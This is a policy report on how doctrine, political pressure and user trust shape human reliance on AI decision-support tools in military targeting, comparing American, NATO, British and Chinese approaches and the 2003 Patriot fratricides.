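# How doctrine, politics and trust shape the use of AI decision support in military targeting

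## How a target reaches approval and where an AI output enters

AI decision-support systems in military targeting analyse data and give people detections, scores, rankings or recommendations about possible targets. A person then decides whether to strike. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on. Armed forces used simpler targeting software for decades before machine learning, for example to detect aircraft in air defence. These older programs follow rules that a programmer wrote, so the same input always gives the same output. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from examples, such as thousands of labelled pictures of missile launchers,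 and reports how closely a new object matches them. Its users often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer.

Governments that use these systems stress that a person makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026, during the war with Iran, that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same statement, quoted in a 2026 report by CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, he added that AI tools can turn work of hours or days into seconds. Both can be true, because a final decision can involve much or little scrutiny. An officer who spends a morning reading the evidence on a building makes the final decision about it, and so does an officer who glances at a name on a screen and presses a key. These decisions differ in how much weight they give the system's output. That weight depends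 not only on the software but also on the military's doctrine and orders, what its organisations reward, what political leaders want and how far the user trusts the output.

### One target, from detection to assessment

Militaries organise targeting as a cycle that runs from a commander's aims through finding, checking, approving and striking a target to assessing the result. Countries divide the cycle differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: goals, target identification, mission execution and assessment. The American version, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six phases, and staffs may run some of them at the same time or go back a step.

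The United States and NATO define "target" differently. The United States defines it as an object or entity that performs a function for the enemy and is being considered for action. NATO's *AJP-3.9* defines it as any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal means. The United States entered a formal reservation because it found NATO's definition too broad.

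Suppose an air force is at war and one of its drones films a truck backing into a warehouse on the edge of a town.

In the first phase of the cycle, before the drone took off, the commander set the objective (here, to stop missile launches), the priorities among types of target and the criteria for identifying them, and decided which officers could approve a strike. Blanchard and Bruun judge that using AI to help set such goals is so far more an aspiration than a practice, although wargaming software may influence leaders indirectly.

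An image-recognition program then draws a box around the truck, labels it a missile launcher and attaches a score of 0.8. This score means an 80% chance that the truck is a launcher only if the army has tested the program on similar footage and found that about eight in ten labels with that score were right. Somebody has also chosen an acceptance threshold, the score above which the army treats an output as a candidate target. If the truck had scored just below it, the intelligence analyst might never have looked at the warehouse, so the program has influenced the decision before any person has considered it.

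The analyst opens a target folder, an electronic file that will hold the intelligence, legal and planning information on the warehouse. Another program may then link a phone that often appears at the warehouse to the phones of suspected officers, and give its owner a score for likely membership of the missile force. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's 2024 report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes this kind of analysis. A person who receives far more calls than anyone else in a network of suspected fighters may be its leader, but could also be someone with an ordinary reason for the calls, such as its electrician. A further program may combine the truck, the phone and older reports and nominate the building itself as a missile store. Israel's Gospel, which nominates buildings, and Lavender, which scores people, are the best-known systems of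 these two kinds.

Combining sources helps because a shape that is unclear on radar may be recognisable as a truck when camera footage is added. But it also hides the separate judgements behind a result. Where one analyst judged the truck, another the phone and a third the building, a single line on a screen may now combine all three judgements. Holland Michel warns that the user can be left with only one choice, whether to rely on the system.

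A targeting officer, or "targeteer" in American usage, turns the folder into an argument for a strike, covering how much the warehouse matters to the missile force, how fast the enemy could replace it, and which part of the building a weapon would have to hit. For targets at high risk of misidentification, or with a possible civilian use, the commander may also ask the national intelligence agencies for a second opinion, which American officers call vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requiring this for every target because it would overload the agencies, and an unfavourable answer does not take away the commander's authority to strike. Their separate manual on target development warns in bold type that a failure of diligence can in extreme cases have "negative strategic repercussions", as Aftergood (2016) reported in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*.

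Every candidate goes through validation. A board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, against whom and with whose approval a force may use its weapons. The board mainly checks the folder against these requirements, so if the folder lists a grain truck as a missile launcher, the warehouse may pass unless a board member checks the footage. Staff also consult the no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies, which may be out of date. A warehouse that passes goes on a list of approved targets. Some forces keep a target bank, a store of targets researched and vetted in advance, and draw on it when a war starts.

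The next phase matches a weapon to the target. Specialists work out which munition would destroy the warehouse, how many are needed and from what angle, and then make a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts civilian harm. Software has done parts of this for years. In one common type, the user enters the weapon, the kind of target and whether civilians are nearby, and the program returns a score. The score is therefore no more reliable than the information entered about civilians. Newer tools do more. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help choose munitions. Other programs can propose complete courses of action, including routes, aircraft and timing, and a planner may find it easier to amend the draft than to replace it.

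Many armed forces set a civilian casualty limit, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or is forbidden. In the American system, targets whose expected harm exceeds a theatre's criteria go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs add that the decision must not rest on the estimate alone. A military lawyer advises throughout on the law and the rules of engagement, but the commander decides whether to approve, change or refuse the target list.

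Before a strike, the crew or the operations centre should confirm that the target still matches the description and location in its folder. This is the last point at which a person may notice, for example, that children are nearby. Planned targets have had days or weeks of preparation, but targets that turn up during operations follow a faster route, and staff may know them in less detail. American forces divide this route into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs note that a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can sometimes complete almost the whole sequence, with much less coordination and approval. On this route, fewer people stand between an AI output and the weapon.

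After the strike, analysts judge whether the weapon hit and what it destroyed. A program can compare pictures from before and after and mark a warehouse as collapsed, but the pictures would look much the same if the building had stored grain. Early damage assessment mostly shows whether the strike worked. Finding out whether the identification was right takes a different kind of inquiry, using ground reports, secondary explosions or captured documents. An army that skips this inquiry learns little about its software's mistakes.

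### The duties that stay with people

Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, bind the people in this chain whether or not a program helped them. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters, military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Feasible precautions include verifying, as far as practicable, that a target is military, choosing weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains all three rules. The ICRC also considers them customary law, which binds states outside the treaty, including the United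 States and Israel.

These rules set no numerical thresholds for how confident an analyst must be, how long a check must last or how many civilian deaths are excessive, so each armed force settles such matters in its own orders and habits. An AI system's output can therefore influence decisions a great deal or very little while every officer believes he is obeying the same law.

Supporters of the software point out that the law obliges commanders to weigh the information reasonably available to them, and that a program can search far more of it than a staff can. The ICRC accepts this, but it objects to basing a legal judgement on one system's output alone, which it thinks is unlikely to meet the obligation. It also wants users to have the time and the means to challenge what they see. The disagreement is about whether the officer has any evidence besides the output. An officer who does can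 use the program to add to what they know, but one who doesn't can only believe or disbelieve the machine, and I doubt the treaty's drafters intended the legal duty to verify to work that way.

Article 36 of the same protocol also requires states to review the legality of new weapons before using them. Blanchard and Bruun report that it is unsettled whether this requirement covers software that only informs a decision. The ICRC thinks it does when the software is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons.

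### What gives an output its weight

Doctrine, a military's official account of how its forces should operate and who decides what, shapes officers slowly, through training and staff courses years before a war. American commanders are to follow joint doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. Rules of engagement are orders for a particular operation, and a headquarters can rewrite them overnight. It can lower an acceptance threshold, raise a civilian casualty limit or hand approval to a more junior officer without changing the software.

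Units have a reason to check targets quickly if they are praised for how many they produce, and slowly if they have to answer for every mistake. Forces usually reward tempo, the number of targets processed or struck in a given time, because it is easy to count. Software also changes the size of the staff. According to CSET, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Most of those 2,000 were presumably moving information around, but some were also in a position to notice an error.

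Political pressure comes from leaders who want quick results, revenge or few losses on their own side, and sometimes from leaders who want restraint. In the American targeting cycle, this pressure enters informally as well as through formal guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense, which shapes the commander's aims in the first phase.

Trust is a matter for the individual user. It is calibrated when the user's reliance on the system matches its accuracy on the task. Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion when they reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

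These influences are easy to confuse because they can produce the same behaviour. An officer who approves a name after a few seconds may think the program is nearly always right. Or she may have no faith in it, but be under an order that allows approval on the output alone, or have a superior who asks each evening for more targets. Training her to be sceptical would help only in the first case. Telling the cases apart requires a comparison in which one influence changed and the others stayed roughly the same, such as the same unit using the same software before and after a new order, but clean comparisons of this kind are rare in war.

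Outsiders can look for signs of how much weight an AI output carries. The clearest is whether the rules let an officer act on the output alone, followed by how many independent checks they require. Independence is difficult because verification means checking a proposed target against evidence other than the system's own output. A second program that draws on the same phone records will repeat the first one's mistake and appear to confirm it. Holland Michel makes a related point about chains of programs in which one finds a threat, the next plans an attack and a third picks the weapon. An early error passes down the chain, and few people are in a position to stop it.

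Time per target is also informative, although a short final approval may follow weeks of work on the target folder. Holland Michel reports estimates that the time needed to find and analyse a target could fall from hours to minutes, and some steps from minutes to seconds. He also cites an experiment published in 2003 in which a planning tool cut a 16-hour planning process to 20 minutes. A fast process is not necessarily a bad one, and speed may be essential when a target will move in ten minutes. But US Army guidance on preventing civilian casualties recommends "tactical patience", which means slowing down to see more, and saved time helps civilians only if someone uses part of it to look again at the target.

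The last trace is the share of outputs that people reject. It is the easiest to misread, and an example with numbers shows why.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an army wants to list the 5,000 enemy fighters among a territory's one million people. A model scores every inhabitant, and headquarters has to choose the acceptance threshold.

With a strict threshold, the model flags 4,000 people, of whom 3,600 are fighters and 400 are not, and it misses 1,400 fighters. With a loose threshold, it flags 10,000 people, of whom 4,500 are fighters and 5,500 are not. The loose threshold therefore adds 6,000 people, only 900 of them fighters.

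Even at the loose setting, a vendor could still advertise the model as 99.4% accurate, because it classifies 994,000 of the million people correctly. Yet more than half of the names on its list are wrong. Fighters are so rare that wrongly listing about half a percent of the other 995,000 inhabitants produces more wrong names than correct ones.

Suppose an analyst who spends half an hour reviewing a name catches 80% of the errors, and one who spends 20 seconds catches 10%. For simplicity, assume neither ever rejects a real fighter.

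| Threshold | Check per name | Analyst-hours | Share of names rejected | Wrong names left | Wrong names as share of approved list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 minutes | 2,000 | 8% | 80 | 2% |
| Strict | 20 seconds | 22 | 1% | 360 | 9% |
| Loose | 30 minutes | 5,000 | 44% | 1,100 | 20% |
| Loose | 20 seconds | 56 | 5.5% | 4,950 | 52% |

All four rows use the same model with the same training and data, but the number of people the army wrongly approves for attack ranges from 80 to 4,950. The whole difference comes from two decisions, where to set the threshold and how long to look, and an order can change either in an afternoon.

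An army might choose badly because careful checks take so long. Twenty analysts working ten hours a day need ten days to check the strict list carefully and 25 days to check the loose one with the same care. A quick check of the strict list takes each of them a little over an hour. Either careful check is hardly practical for a commander who needs targets tonight.

The rejection column is easy to misread. An army that rejects 1% of its system's suggestions could cite this as proof of 99% accuracy, but in the second row the system is 90% accurate and the analysts have missed nine in ten of its errors. The 44% rejection rate in the third row might embarrass the developers, but it comes from analysts who are doing their job. Readers can use a rejection rate to judge how much weight analysts give the system's output only if they also have an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong,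 which armed forces rarely publish.

The table also counts only mistaken identity. It leaves out bystanders near a correctly identified fighter, whose protection depends on the civilian casualty limit. If the rules allowed up to five expected civilian deaths per strike, one strike on each of the 3,680 names left on the strict list after the careful check could result in as many as 18,400 expected civilian deaths within that limit, even if every name were correct.

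## What American, NATO, British and Chinese doctrine requires of users

Published doctrine does not set the acceptance threshold or the length of the check, the two factors that determined the outcome in the invented example. Armed forces set both in the orders for a particular campaign, which governments usually keep secret. American, NATO and British documents specify who may approve a strike and who is accountable for it, and they often refer in general terms to human judgement. China does not publish its operational doctrine, so outsiders rely on articles by Chinese officers and military academics.

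### The American directive and the tools it leaves out

The American text that comes up most often in this debate is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon left "appropriate" open on purpose. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, American officials explained that the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. They also said the judgement need not come at the moment of firing, because a commander who understands how a weapon behaves and decides where and when to switch it on has already exercised some.

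The directive sets more concrete duties around this phrase. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. Operators need training and a readable interface, and the relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. A new autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from that review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attack. The directive bans no type of weapon, although Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, found a widespread belief that it does, even inside the Defense Department.

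The directive expressly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", so none of these duties applies to a program that only produces a list of suggested targets, unless the program is part of a weapon. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that find possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank the ones selected, as long as the operator does the selecting. The same image-recognition model could therefore fall under the directive in a missile battery's fire-control computer but outside it on an analyst's workstation.

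There is a case for treating autonomous weapons and advisory programs differently. Blanchard and Bruun point out that an autonomous weapon's mistake in identifying a target can lead to an immediate attack, whereas a wrong recommendation does harm only if a person acts on it. That person is the safeguard, but they also warn that automation bias can turn the person into a "passive approver". Directive 3000.09 contains no rule on how the person should check an advisory program's output.

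Other texts bind the user of a tool that only recommends, though more loosely. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reported for CNN in May 2026 that the rules of engagement and the law of war still apply, but that the law sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process AI may be used, beyond making commanders responsible. A Pentagon official told him that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

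In February 2020 the Pentagon also adopted five ethical principles for AI, which cover advisory software as well as weapons. Staff should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and have an appropriate understanding of how the technology works. Developers should define a system's uses, test it for those uses throughout its life, and make sure someone can switch it off.

A 2021 memo added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, including verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed how ten AI projects were following them and published the results in October 2026. Some of the projects identify targets or help with tactical decisions. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of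 the memo that "it's not a department instruction". Most project teams had taken at least first steps toward following the tenets, but four of the ten officials said their requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The review covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, so it cannot give a rate for the whole department. Monitoring matters for targeting because a score that was accurate in testing may become inaccurate after the enemy changes its trucks, and without monitoring the user would have no way of knowing.

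Critics who want to close the gap disagree about how. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the chain of software that directs force as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill is narrower and would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called that a "big change". A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a yearly review of the text. The deadline fell in early September, and no replacement appears to be public.

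### American targeting doctrine and the estimate of civilian harm

*Joint Publication 3-60* applies more widely than Directive 3000.09 because it covers how American forces choose targets, whichever tools they use. The 2018 edition, which includes rules on validation and optional vetting, is the latest publicly available in full. The Joint Staff revised the doctrine in September 2024 and again, without an announcement, in April 2026. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* first described the April revision that June, based on an unclassified copy its reporters had reviewed.

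The passage that drew attention is in a new chapter on the future of targeting. It predicts a shift from humans initiating actions, as they do today, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These predictions do not authorize an officer to let a program start an attack. In response to the article, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

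Other passages matter more to an officer using an AI recommendation today. The military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for complying with the law and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tool they use. The doctrine also states that AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it, and to raise tempo. It states that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any.

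The doctrine's approach to verification is harder to assess. According to the new text, AI may quickly compare data from several platforms "to corroborate veracity of collected information". That is an independent check only if the nomination did not already draw on the same data, and the passages Bloomberg News quotes do not require the corroborating evidence to come from outside the system that made the nomination. Several targeting experts cited by Bloomberg hope for an outside check, in which software would compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

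The Joint Chiefs' instruction on no-strike lists and collateral damage estimates, CJCSI 3160.01, sets the firmest American procedure, which applies however the target was selected. The Pentagon released the 2009 edition under freedom-of-information law, and later editions may differ in detail. The method has five levels, and staff begin by asking whether the weapon's effects could reach any civilian or protected object. If they could, staff consider other munitions, fuzes and angles of attack to keep those objects out of danger. They go on to the fifth level only if this fails, and there they estimate casualties from tables of how many people usually occupy each type of building by day and by night.

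A Pentagon briefing from the same year reduces the method to five questions, the first of which is whether the attacker can positively identify the target as one that the rules of engagement allow. Specialists work through the rest on the assumption that the identification is correct. If a program has mistaken a grain store for a missile store, they may calculate the blast correctly, choose a small bomb that spares the house next door, and produce a low estimate of collateral damage. The method also leaves out passers-by whose presence intelligence could not have predicted. A low estimate is therefore no evidence that the identification was right, although the completed paperwork might well reassure a hurried officer.

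### NATO's national vetoes and shared software

The current public edition of NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, dates from November 2021. Under this doctrine, the North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat, approves the broad sets of targets for an operation. Staff then develop, vet and validate individual targets within those sets, much as American staffs do, and the military commander approves a prioritised list.

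Member governments keep a say after that. They attach caveats, which are national restrictions on what their own forces may do, and their representatives at the headquarters can refuse a particular target for their own aircraft. In the 2011 campaign over Libya, for example, Dutch fighters patrolled the no-fly zone but did not bomb ground targets. These controls are meant to keep each state in control of its own forces and legal obligations. As a side effect, officers and lawyers who had no part in developing a target may examine it again, under different instructions. This is probably the closest that any of the doctrines compared here comes to an independent check, although the commander can offer a refused target to another member's aircraft.

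NATO also adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. Their section on responsibility uses the same flexible phrase as the American principles of 2020, "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

In April 2025 NATO announced that it had bought a version of the Maven Smart System from its American developer, Palantir, for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. The purchase took about six months from the statement of the requirement, and NATO described it as one of the fastest in its history.

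Caveats give a government limited control over a shared platform. It can refuse a target that its representative sees on the list, but it can't object in the same way to an acceptance threshold, or to the training data behind a score, if it doesn't know what they are. A veto also has no effect on targets that never reach the list because the software ranked them low. This problem follows from how caveats work, and it doesn't show that any member has yet approved a bad strike because of the software.

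In a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, an officer describes a scenario in which a commander must act on a coalition partner's AI model. Australia is not in NATO, but its officers also serve in coalitions that use a partner's tools. The model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94, and a partner cell whose members the commander has never met has spent sixteen hours on the underlying intelligence. The commander has ninety seconds, thirty of which go to the legal officer. The commander asks whether they are operating "to their standard or ours", and finds no published Australian doctrine that answers the question.

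The article proposes procedures that units could adopt without waiting for new doctrine. Before approval, the legal officer would ask whether the target can be distinguished as lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". A second officer would also have to agree if expected civilian harm exceeded a set level or the recommendation came from a partner's tool. The legal officer's question directly tests verification in the sense used here, and the published American, NATO and British texts have no equivalent aimed at AI recommendations.

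### Britain's dependable AI policy

Britain uses *AJP-3.9* for targeting and adds its own policy on AI, which the Ministry of Defence set out in 2022 in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. As quoted in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, the ministry is "very clear that there must be context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like Directive 3000.09, this wording doesn't specify how much human involvement is required, and it covers weapons but not programs that only recommend targets.

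*JSP 936*, the British ministry's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, goes further than the earlier Directive 3000.09. It covers AI across the department, including advisory tools, and calls for "appropriate human oversight". Teams must assess a system's ethical risks before using it, and the main defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI. A British targeting tool should therefore come with a named owner and a record of its known weaknesses. This preparation is valuable, but it governs the system more than the individual decision, so an analyst may still have only twenty seconds to use a well-documented tool.

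Ministers have meanwhile pressed for speed. The Ministry of Defence is building a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons, and wants battlefield decisions "made and executed faster", as quoted in the Morning Star, a British newspaper. By June 2026 some officials wanted to make human involvement optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said that "there must be a human in the loop" but indicated that machines might make targeting decisions themselves in exceptional circumstances, according to the Financial Times story excerpted in *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026). His remark concerned autonomous weapons and did not change the 2022 policy, but it suggests that the term "context-appropriate" could be stretched to cover such exceptions.

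### What Chinese military writers expect of machines

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) issued a new outline for joint operations in 2020 but kept the text secret. The public material consists of official statements, journal articles and commentary in the military press. It discusses future war and contains no evidence of how the PLA, which last fought a large war in 1979, would use targeting software in combat.

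China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese military writers usually call it intelligentised warfare, meaning combat in which AI is used throughout reconnaissance, command and weapons, and the side that decides faster has the advantage. Some of them expect fighting to become too fast for human thought, with people setting aims and limits in advance and machines acting within them.

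The Chinese military's doubts about its own officers may lead it to rely more on machines. For years its press has repeated a formula known as the "five incapables", which holds that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Dennis Blasko, a retired American officer who follows this press closely, described the pattern in 2019. Some Western analysts, including Elsa Kania in a 2017 study, have suggested that an army with these worries and a habit of centralising authority may be readier than the American military to rely on automation. This is plausible but uncertain, because Chinese commentators mostly use the formula to demand better officers through harder and more realistic training.

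The Chinese Communist Party's control of the PLA discourages reliance on AI recommendations. Units have political commissars alongside their commanders, and Party committees take major decisions collectively. A recommendation that nobody can explain fits badly with this system because the committee has to answer for the decision. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at a Chinese military college had built a virtual commander for war games but kept it in the laboratory, since the Party's authority over the armed forces rules out giving it real command. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI the same year and found technical concerns as well, including shortages of good data and systems too opaque to trust.

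On balance, Chinese military writing seems to favour heavy use of machines for analysis and for fast decisions at lower levels, while senior leaders set aims and make major choices. If the PLA built such a system, a junior officer might find a recommendation hard to reject, because it would reflect his superiors' plan as well as the program's score. This is conjecture, since the PLA's orders are secret. In its diplomacy, China maintains that weapons must stay under human control.

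### Why "a human decides" settles so little

All these governments assign the decision to people, and the Israeli military describes its targeting systems as "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". These statements would not distinguish good practice from bad, because in the invented example the army that spends 5,000 hours on checking and the army that spends 56 could both truthfully say that humans made every decision.

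Officials can reasonably defend the vagueness. A rule of thirty minutes per target would be far too slow for a ship under missile attack and unnecessary for a lone tank in a desert. Time is also a crude measure, since an analyst can spend half an hour rereading the same mistaken report. But rules can vary with circumstances. The article on The Cove suggests a matrix of targeting phase, tempo and the AI's role, with a required procedure in each cell. Officers could then know before a shift what counts as an adequate check of a recommendation to strike a moving target, for example.

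The other defence is responsibility, since a commander who may face an investigation has a motive to ask where a recommendation came from. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would consider whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output. But investigators judge what is reasonable partly by what the commander could have done in the time available. If a headquarters gives each officer twenty seconds to decide, each may have acted reasonably. Whoever organised the work that way made the more important decision, perhaps months earlier, and the written doctrine hardly addresses it.

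The table's American row includes Bloomberg's account of the unpublished 2026 text, and its Chinese row draws only on military writing and official statements.

| | Who must approve | Independent check required | Position on speed | Left to the commander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The commander with authority for the target; higher authority if expected civilian harm exceeds the set limit | Validation of every target; outside vetting optional; no separate evidence required for AI output | AI will raise tempo; forces should avoid over-reliance | What "appropriate" judgement means, time per target, whether to seek vetting |
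| NATO | The Council for sets of targets; the commander for individual ones; each nation for its own forces | Vetting and validation; national review where a government insists on it | Faster procedures for urgent targets; the AI principles set no pace | Time per target and use of the software, within national caveats |
| Britain | The commander under NATO procedure | As for NATO, plus a risk assessment of the AI system before use | Decisions should be "made and executed faster" | How much human involvement the context requires |
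| China | Commanders and Party committees; detailed rules secret | Unknown | Writers see faster decisions as decisive | Unknown; writers favour central control |

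## Patriot and Aegis: two American air-defence systems under different doctrines

For decades the US Army and the US Navy have run similar air-defence automation under different instructions to their crews. This pair of cases comes closer than any other to showing how doctrine affects a user's reliance on a machine. The Army's Patriot is a land-based battery of radar and missile launchers, and the Navy's Aegis is the combat system of its cruisers and destroyers. Both find aircraft and missiles by radar, follow each one as a "track", help the crew sort friend from enemy and guide missiles to the target. The accidents that made them a standard example happened in 1988 and 2003, when their software followed rules written by programmers, unlike the learned models in newer targeting tools.

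### What each system automates

Both systems rely partly on identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Otherwise they classify a track mainly by its position, speed and electronic emissions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET paper by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), compares the two systems' operating modes. On an Aegis ship, "doctrine" also means a set of rules that the crew switches on in the computer.

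| What the computer does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the track; the user decides what it is | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels the track as friend, unknown or hostile | IFF and identification doctrines | Automatic identification mode |
| Picks out threats; the user fires | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Fires unless a user stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

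The third row comes closest to decision support, since the computer proposes a target and a person decides.

The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains why it changed its mind. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop a Soviet nuclear salvo at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and ambiguous tracks are common. But in the 1991 Gulf War it had to stop ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through each step, so crews switched to automatic. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns. The Army was confident after the war and kept the automatic mode, then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley warned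 against this course in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

### The two shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The crew had about a minute to respond. They interrogated the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply and fired in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concluded that the crew had complied with their rules of engagement.

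The inquiry listed contributory causes on both sides. Programmers had written the computer's criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado fitted those criteria. The board thought they should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. The board judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had held their fire.

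The crew interrogated the aircraft before firing and got no IFF reply, but this check added little because the computer had already counted the missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The same broken transponder misled both the crew and the computer. A battalion officer watching the wider air picture could have made an independent check.

Commanders responded by adding a second check. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher to ready. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired, and the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot,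 Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004), died instantly.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He has some stake in that view because he had predicted the trouble, but the British inquiry described the training in almost the same words.

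The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas. It rated eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The board blamed the shootdowns of friendly aircraft on three weaknesses: an IFF system that had long performed poorly in exercises, poor data links between air-defence systems, and a "largely automatic" operating protocol under which operators had learned to trust the software. That protocol would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce a shootdown. The invented army in the first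 section also had few targets among many non-targets, with 5,000 fighters to find among a million people.

### How far the comparison holds

Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference between the services to organisation. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default because ballistic missiles leave so little time, and a later Army study criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy manual warned trainees that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews who got no reply to send as many aircraft as possible to the contact.

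An Army crew learned to treat the machine as right, while a Navy crew learned to ask whether it was broken. But the Navy also advised sailors that if time was short and no correct reply came, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Navy crew in the Patriot battery's position, with a minute left and a Tornado on the screen that was not replying, would have had instructions to do what the Army crew did.

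The comparison has other weaknesses. Patriot crews in 2003 were looking for ballistic missiles and had no general air-defence task, and the crew that shot down the Tornado was cut off from most of the network. An Aegis crew works on one ship with its captain in the room. Nobody has published how often each service's crews misidentified tracks, or how often they caught a mistake in time, so the argument rests on a handful of accidents. The 1991 manual also came out three years after the worst of the Navy's accidents, so it can't show what that crew had learned.

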